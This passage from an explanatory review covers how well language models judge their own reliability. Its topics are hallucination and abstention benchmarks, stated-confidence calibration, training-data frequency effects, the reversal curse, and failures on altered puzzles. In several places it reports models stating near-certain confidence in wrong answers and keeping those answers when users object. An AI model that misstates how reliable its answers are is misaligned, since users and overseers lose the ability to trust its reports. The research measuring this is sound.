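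Writing out steps does not fully explain the difference, because the prompt asked the chat models to reason step by step too. The comparison also mixes models of different sizes and ages. The researchers classed Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a reasoning model, but the two responded to difficulty about equally well.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Tests that allow models to abstain have more recent results. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on AI models. If a model gives C right answers and W wrong ones to N questions, the three main measures are

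$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{N-C},\qquad \text{net score}=100\times\frac{C-W}{N}.$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are wrong.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. This implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was far more likely to abstain when it could not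 answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Scores have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models had positive scores, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. Artificial Analysis later gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a score of 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in that round, at 57%, but scored only 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* then listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. All these scores come from the original version of the test. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable.

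The hallucination rate does not measure calibration. Suppose a model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions, answers all of them and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated and gains a net 20 points, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it abstained on none of the 40 it got wrong. A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original version, 1%. The three measures are therefore best read together, and none shows how confident a model was in an answer it gave.

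### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, does record confidence. Scale Labs, part of the company Scale AI, uses each model's stated confidence to calculate a root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr)^2}$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error uses the same terms as expected calibration error (ECE), so N counts both right and wrong answers. But it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. In the earlier example of 100 answers, ECE was 0.145 and RMS error would be 0.182.

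*Humanity's Last Exam*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, reproduces Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026, which predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is at most its RMS error, so the last column below adds that error to the accuracy to give an upper limit on average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
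|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Calibration error has fallen over time. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. But calibration error can fall because a model is right more often, even if it is no better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's error is 34 points lower than Nova Pro's, yet both results are compatible with an average confidence of about 80%, so higher accuracy could account for nearly all of the difference.

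Errors in the answer key also affect these figures, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked confidently wrong if the official answer is false. A July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Even so, no plausible number of faulty answers would explain an error of 80 points.

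### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

Some questions have no right answer, for example because they omit a necessary quantity or assume something false. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models decline to answer such questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) cites it and three other papers as evidence that post-training tends to make reasoning models overconfident and poor at abstaining. This claim seems to conflict with the good calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval.

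An experiment with answerable questions suggests that the effect depends on what the training rewards. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics problems. One version of each model was rewarded only for right answers and for following the required format. Another was trained with CALIBER, in which the model also states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each statement falls with the square of its distance from the target.

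The models were tested on new problems from the same mathematics set and on three sets unlike the training data: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 30-billion-parameter model, based on the confidence it stated after answering.

| Test set | Before this training | Rewarded for right answers | CALIBER | Accuracy when rewarded for right answers |
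|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 83.3% |
| GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 59.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 57.4% |
| SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only right answers improved accuracy on every set but made calibration worse. In each row, the resulting model's accuracy and ECE add up to between 99% and 100%, as they would if it stated about 99% confidence on every question. Its confidence also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from 0.503 to 0.528, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

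CALIBER reduced ECE in every row, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The larger model was about as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, although its accuracy was 24 points lower. A model can therefore stay calibrated under a shift that makes it much less accurate. But ECE still reached 0.399 on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues also chose which training checkpoint to report partly by its calibration on the mathematics test, so the first row may slightly overstate how well calibrated the model is.

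The results are compatible with those from LifeEval. Finlay and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards, whereas Michael and colleagues compared finished products whose training differed in many unpublished ways. Reasoning can give a model evidence about how likely it is to be right, but rewarding it only for right answers does not teach it to report that evidence. Neither study tested whether the models recognised unanswerable questions.

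### Which warning signals survive a shift

Zollo and colleagues compared stated confidence with two other possible warning signals, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, in nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested two versions of a new method called BASC, which learns to predict agreement from a single answer. For each question in a calibration set, the model answers twice, and BASC records whether the two answers match. It then uses these records either to rescale the token probabilities or to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Neither version requires the correct answers.

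To test the effect of distribution shift, BASC was fitted on one dataset and applied to another. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset and when they came from different ones.

| Signal | Mathematics, same | Mathematics, different | General questions, same | General questions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
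| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a probe | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The first three rows barely change because those signals were not fitted to a calibration set. Their stability also confirms that the test questions were equally hard in both conditions. The two BASC rows get worse, so what the method learned on one dataset only partly transferred to another. On mathematics, rescaled token probabilities were worse than raw ones. The probe worsened less and still had a lower ECE than either token probabilities or stated confidence.

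Agreement over many samples was the best signal under shift, but it takes a lot of compute. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when asked the car-wash question with a bare prompt. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC would have the same problem, because it learns to predict agreement rather than correctness.

Probes trained on correct answers have a similar weakness. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge them with a single "Yes" or "No", without running them or reasoning first. They checked the programs with test suites and asked which signals predicted whether the model's verdict was right. They trained the probes on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on programs in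 the same language or another. The figures are AUROC values, which measure how well each signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones, but not whether it is calibrated.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, different | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all activations in a layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
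| Probe on the part that controls the verdict | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The probability of the verdict was a stable but weak predictor, and for gpt-oss it was close to useless. The ordinary probe did much better than that in the language it was trained on, but its score fell by about 0.1 in a new one. For the last row, Campos and colleagues looked for a small part of the activations that changes the verdict when copied from one program to another. When the probe was restricted to that part, its score fell less in a new language for Qwen3-Coder, but not for gpt-oss.

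Performance dropped more when the benchmark changed. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the ordinary probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.639 when trained on similar tasks, but only 0.480, slightly worse than chance, when trained on the algorithmic puzzles of LiveCodeBench. Campos and colleagues also measured agreement by comparing the model's activations across several programs for the same problem, and found no consistent advantage over signals from a single pass. Two correct programs can look quite different, so agreement may be harder to measure in code than in short answers.

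Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a more encouraging result on a much simpler task. They gave models a list that paired nouns with actions, followed by a block of random tokens, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the right action from the activations and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning. Across 16 small open-weight models, this raised AUROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. In a further test on six models, the advantage averaged 0.100 under three shifts, such as new nouns and actions, without retraining the probe. The answer is always in the prompt in this task, so the probe can detect when a model fails to use information it has, but it could not supply a fact that the model never learned.

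### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

Many of these results do not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because unfamiliar questions also tend to be hard. SimpleQA is unlike the mathematics that Finlay and colleagues used for training, but it is also much harder, and accuracy fell from about 80% to 5%. Difficulty alone caused overconfidence in LifeEval, so the high ECE on SimpleQA does not show how much the shift contributed. Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience have the same problem because they report results on difficult questions without sorting them by familiarity.

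The results on GPQA and TriviaQA come closer to separating the two. After CALIBER training, the larger model got 58% of GPQA questions and 57% of TriviaQA questions right, so they were about equally hard for it. But its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA, a difference that overall accuracy cannot explain. The two sets also differ in subject and format (GPQA is multiple choice and TriviaQA is not), and both are unlike the training problems.

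Zollo et al. and Campos et al. separate difficulty from shift more cleanly, because they change the data used to fit the detector while keeping the test material the same. Campos et al. used the same pool of problems in all three languages and kept training problems out of the test, so harder test questions could not explain why their probes got worse. These experiments show how shift affects the detector, but not whether the language model's own confidence would stay too high on unfamiliar material that is no harder.

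Detectors may also be recognising hard problems rather than individual mistakes. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts only on programs written for the same problem, AUROC under language shift fell to about 0.62 for all the Qwen3-Coder probes, from 0.67–0.73 across all problems. Much of the probes' apparent skill came from identifying problems on which the model was unreliable. This makes them more useful for deciding which problems need checking than for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

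None of these studies varies how familiar the material is to the model while holding difficulty fixed. A study could do this by selecting common and rare facts that a model recalls equally often and comparing its confidence in the two groups. If the model were more confident about the rare facts, unfamiliarity would be adding to its overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty.

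## How much does accuracy depend on how often, and in what form, something appeared in training?

When a model answers without writing out steps, its accuracy can depend heavily on how often the numbers, fact or version of the task appeared in its training data. Models from 2022 and 2023 showed gaps of tens of percentage points between common and rare versions of equally simple problems. Reasoning models have closed much of this gap where a known procedure leads to the answer, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy, not confidence.

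### Holding the task fixed

The basic experiment uses a task whose rule is the same for every input and varies only how common something is. Researchers may vary the terms (24 × 18 or 23 × 18), the version of the task (alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order), or the correct answer (an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words). Someone who has mastered the rule should do about equally well on common and rare items. If a model does much better on the common ones, frequency is a likely explanation, although they may also be easier for some other reason.

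### Numbers and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and a public training corpus. They counted how often each number occurs in the corpus, then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Their main measure compares accuracy on the most common and least common tenths of the first numbers:

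$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{top }10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom }10\%)$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap Δ of 77.6 points. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the corpus.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gap. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are common in text and easy to multiply, which could explain part of the gap. The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, where the model only had to add a zero and was always right when given 16 examples.

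The evidence of a causal effect is better for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. The count is rough, because a document can mention both names without stating the fact. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

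Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them. By contrast, human annotators, who could read the background text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

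Accuracy on rare facts improves slowly as models get larger. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that competitive accuracy on these facts would take about a quadrillion parameters. Giving the model a relevant document was more promising than making it larger. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relation between frequency and recall in several languages in OLMo, another model with public training data. The relation appeared early in training and strengthened over time.

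Terms that are rare in training data can be common in practice. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) gives the example of "AVSS", which doctors write for "afebrile, vital signs stable". It occurs 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but only 12 times with its expansion in OLMo's training corpus. Every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed the question about it. Across all the abbreviations compared, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15. This is the covariate shift described earlier with doctors' notes, and a user would have no reason to think the question unusual.

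### Common and rare versions of a task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Three shifts are common in online text. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and included an example.

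GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift. Complexity cannot explain its failure at a shift of 2, because a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3. The table shows other pairs that McCoy and colleagues tested with GPT-4.

| Task | First version | Accuracy | Second version | Accuracy |
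|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its inputs and outputs often appear together in text. In the sorting tasks, GPT-4 had a large accuracy gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but almost none between ascending and descending numerical order. This is what one would expect if frequency caused the gap, because in a large sample of web text, alphabetical order was about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, whereas the frequencies of ascending and descending order differed by a factor of only 1.5.

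These counts come from public text, not from GPT-4's own training data, and they do not correspond perfectly to its accuracy. Rot-13 was the most common cipher in the sample, but GPT-4 was more accurate with shifts of 1 and 3.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for rules that contradict the usual ones. In one task, models had to work out what a Python program would do if list positions started at 1 instead of Python's usual 0. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it understood the changed rule, but it still did substantially worse on the changed tasks, even when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. In most cases the models did better than chance, so they had some ability that was not tied to the usual rule. Lack of practice may not explain the whole drop, since a well-practised rule can also interfere with a new one.

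### When the right answer is unlikely

McCoy and colleagues also kept the cipher fixed and varied the sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, its accuracy was 97% for ordinary sentences and 53% for improbable ones. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output.

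In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in which each letter had been moved forward 13 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". In this code, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja", so only the last letter of the coded word rules out the more natural sentence.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded text depends on how well it fits the code and on how likely it was beforehand:

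$$\frac{P(\text{own}\mid\text{bjy})}{P(\text{owl}\mid\text{bjy})}=\frac{P(\text{bjy}\mid\text{own})}{P(\text{bjy}\mid\text{owl})}\times\frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{owl})}$$

Suppose that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". A program that applies the cipher exactly still decodes "bjy" as "owl", because "own" can't produce "bjy". A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly might, from the cipher alone, treat "bjy" as only 1,000 times as likely to come from "owl" as from "own". The combined odds are then 10,000/1,000, or 10 to 1, in favour of "own", so the model is about 91% confident in the wrong word. If more training on the cipher raised the 1,000 to 1,000,000, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl".

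The numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a language model performs this calculation internally. But the formula helps explain why frequency and likelihood matter together. When a cipher is rare, the model can get little evidence from the coded text, so its answer depends mostly on which text is likely regardless of the message. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula also implies that tests on ordinary sentences overstate how well a model can decode a cipher, since it can predict some of the words from context.

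In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o made this kind of error even after describing the method correctly. It had to decode the random letters "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the second string correctly but replacing the first with an English word. Similarly, language models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones, according to *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects.

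In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues ran a small test related to confidence. They collected 15 wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, word swapping and a rare cipher, and asked it to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 (very easy) to 10. It rated all 15 questions 1, so the ratings gave no warning of these failures. A difficulty rating is not a probability of being correct, however. The test also included only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 gave different ratings when it was right.

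### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on a fact in one form may also fail to produce it in another. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training data always gave the name first, prompting with a description of the film made the director's name no more likely than a random word. This measures the probability of the right answer, but does not show how confident the models were in a wrong one.

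*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B" can mislead, because swapping the two sides does not always give a valid statement. For example, "a dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog. A fair test needs a true inverse, such as "was directed by" for "directed".

The failure occurs because a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, training on name-first sentences updates the weights that lead from the name to the film but leaves those that lead from the film to the name at zero, so the right name gains no advantage over any other.

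Changing the training reduces the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. The models did much better on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps from the text around them. Both learned facts with the description first, then had to give the description from the name. GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

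These remedies may work by training the model in the direction it had not practiced. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal succeeds only if training explicitly makes the model predict the entity it will later need to recall. Their measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that the two directions are stored separately, with little sign of a single fact that the model can use in both.

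The reversal curse therefore persists where a model learns from left to right and the training data states a fact in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues note that it still appears after training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts account for a large share of mentions and most facts are rare. A reasoning model might get around it by listing possible directors and checking what each has made, but only if the list includes the right name.

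### What changed with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. O1-preview was much more accurate than the older models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%.

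o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable sentence. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. This 45-point gap compares with 38 points for GPT-4, so o1-preview was no less sensitive to likelihood in this test, although it made far fewer errors overall. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may be biased towards likely text when it writes its steps, and towards lines of reasoning that lead to more plausible answers.

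Near-perfect scores can hide an effect of task frequency, but the effect appeared in o1-preview when two tasks were made harder. The model was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word in the list began with "i". It was also better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the sentences were less likely, but it did about equally well on the most likely sentences.

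Frequency also affected how many tokens o1-preview used before answering. It used many more for second-letter acronyms and for the rarer cipher, even where its accuracy was nearly the same on both versions. It used about the same number on both versions of the other three tasks. Improbable answers took more tokens in all four tasks that tested them. Longer reasoning may therefore be some warning that a problem is unfamiliar, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure confidence or test whether length predicted errors.

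Later evidence is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used shift ciphers to test a method for writing better instructions, with models such as Llama 3.1 405B and the reasoning model o3-mini. The method helped most with rare shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. This suggests some models could carry out the procedure but did not reliably do so from an ordinary prompt. But GPT-4o got worse in some cases, partly because it often confused the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet.

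*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test of six newer models. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning. On one of the five questions, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers in 100 attempts to 100. Two Claude models were always correct, even without reasoning. The test did not compare common and rare answers, but at 99.3% accuracy, how often an answer appeared in training could make almost no difference on these questions.

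Researchers do not seem to have repeated the full set of frequency experiments on the leading models of 2026. The evidence so far suggests that the accuracy gap between common and rare versions of short, well-defined tasks has shrunk greatly. Frequency may now matter more for how much reasoning a model does, or for accuracy on harder versions of these tasks. Its effect on recall of facts should be more likely to persist, because a model without a search tool cannot work out an arbitrary birthday by reasoning longer.

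### Memorisation or less practice?

A language model may do better on common inputs because it has memorised more of the answers or because it has had more practice with the same method, just as a person may multiply by 24 faster than by 23 for either reason. The distinction hardly arises for facts, since a model can recall Dante's birthplace only by memorising it. On a task with a procedure, a model that has only memorised answers should fail wherever it has not stored one, whereas a model that has had limited practice with the method should succeed some of the time, and more often when it works through the steps.

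Some results suggest memorisation. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked the multiplications by how often the first number occurred near the correct answer, the gap in GPT-J's accuracy between common and rare cases rose from 77.6 to 89.9 points. Memorised products would explain the increase, although easy products may also be common in text. GPT-4's results on ciphers are harder to classify. It probably hadn't memorised half the rot-13 test sentences in coded form, but a general method for shifting letters should also have worked with a shift of 2. It may have learned separate letter or common-word mappings for each popular cipher. Reasoning models can apply a more general method by writing out the steps.

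*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence against pure memorisation. Ruis et al. estimated which training documents most influenced the answers that two models (7 and 35 billion parameters) gave to factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematics problem. The influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution, for example with a formula or code, which suggests that the models had learned a method they could apply to other numbers.

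The study covered 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, a small part of what such models train on, so some answers may have appeared in documents outside the sample. The mathematics was also simple. The finding is compatible with the effects of frequency, since a model can learn a method from worked examples and still apply it less reliably to unfamiliar numbers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract procedures before ordinary text, code or mathematics helped it learn from that later material, so practice with a procedure can help even when the content changes.

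Frequency may also affect how a model represents what it knows. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its currency. It measured how well a single linear function could map the model's representation of each country to the right currency. This score correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the two names occurred together in training, and larger models needed far fewer occurrences to reach a high score. Repetition may therefore help a model learn a regular pattern as well as individual facts, though the correlation does not prove this.

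A model can also use the frequency of a name as a shortcut to the answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B early in training on questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. Within the first 200 training steps, the model's choices followed how common the names were on seven of nine kinds of comparison. Large countries often get more mentions than small ones, so this rule can give right answers without any knowledge of area. It fails when the smaller country is mentioned more often, and more training on pairs where the rule works could make the model rely on it more.

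## Why do models that solve a problem fail on altered or longer versions of it?

A model can solve a problem and fail on a slightly altered version because it memorised the original, used a shortcut, was misled by irrelevant text, or made an error somewhere in a longer answer. All four can cause the same drop in accuracy, so the drop alone does not show which one is responsible. Most of the failures below come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones. Only the first study examined confidence as well as accuracy.

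### Alice's brothers and sisters

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? Each has seven, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, each brother has M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave dozens of models four versions of this problem, each with different numbers. They asked each version at least 30 times per prompt wording. When the prompt let models write out their working, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored far below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

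Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. The June 2023 GPT-4 model was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Asking the model to think carefully and check its work did not remove this variation. The versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first, so the numbers may not be the only cause, but neither change affects how to solve the problem.

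Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models lacked a basic skill. They kept the description of the family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored near zero on the original problem did well on these questions, and most of the swings in their scores disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control because it has the same answer as the original, M + 1, and also requires counting Alice, whereas a model can answer the question about the sister's brothers by copying a number from the text.

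Reasoning models did better, but many were still unreliable. To avoid problems that might have been in the training data, Nezhurina and colleagues tested the models on newer variants. One variant replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends who all know each other. The table compares accuracy on this variant with published scores on two sets of much harder mathematics problems.

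| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The versions of a longer puzzle about two circles of colleagues differ in only one number. OpenAI's o3-mini solved one version more than 90% of the time and another less than 10%. Any ambiguity in the wording would be the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. Even o1-preview, close to perfect on several other variants, ranged from below 60% to above 80% across versions. The best-known models in these tests date from January 2025 or earlier, a year before the paper appeared.

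The study also shows that training on a problem can hide the weakness. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the original Alice problem became public. It solved all four versions almost every time, as well as versions with Bob in Alice's place, but did badly on an unpublished variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem and got much the same pattern, with near-perfect scores on most of the original versions and poor ones on the variant. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't establish that they were the cause.

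### How confident were the wrong answers?

Nezhurina and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as precisely as possible. Ordinary language models usually expressed high certainty in wrong answers and gave plausible-sounding explanations for them. They often kept those answers when users objected. These are confident failures, but the evidence is mainly sample replies, with no measure of calibration error. It also does not show whether the models were less certain when wrong than when right.

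GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. Over 60 attempts, their most common answer was four. The correct answer is five, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

However, the sampling settings exaggerate this agreement. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature T changes each token's probability p as follows:

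$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.1, the exponent is 10. A model that originally gives two answers probabilities of 55% and 45% will produce the first about 88% of the time. The calculation is exact for a one-token answer but only a rough guide when the model writes out its reasoning. Near-unanimous wrong answers may therefore come from a model whose original probabilities were much more evenly split. The same effect can turn small changes in probability into large swings in accuracy, although Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings gave the same main pattern.

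### New numbers in familiar mathematics problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a broader test than four versions of one puzzle. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. Rules kept the results sensible, for example by ensuring that the answer was a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions each.

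The researchers also made the problems longer by adding one or two relevant clauses. For example, they added a second price cut and then a discount for large bills to a problem about the price of a phone call. In a last set of problems, they added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. All the prompts included eight worked examples. The table shows accuracy for some of the 25 models.

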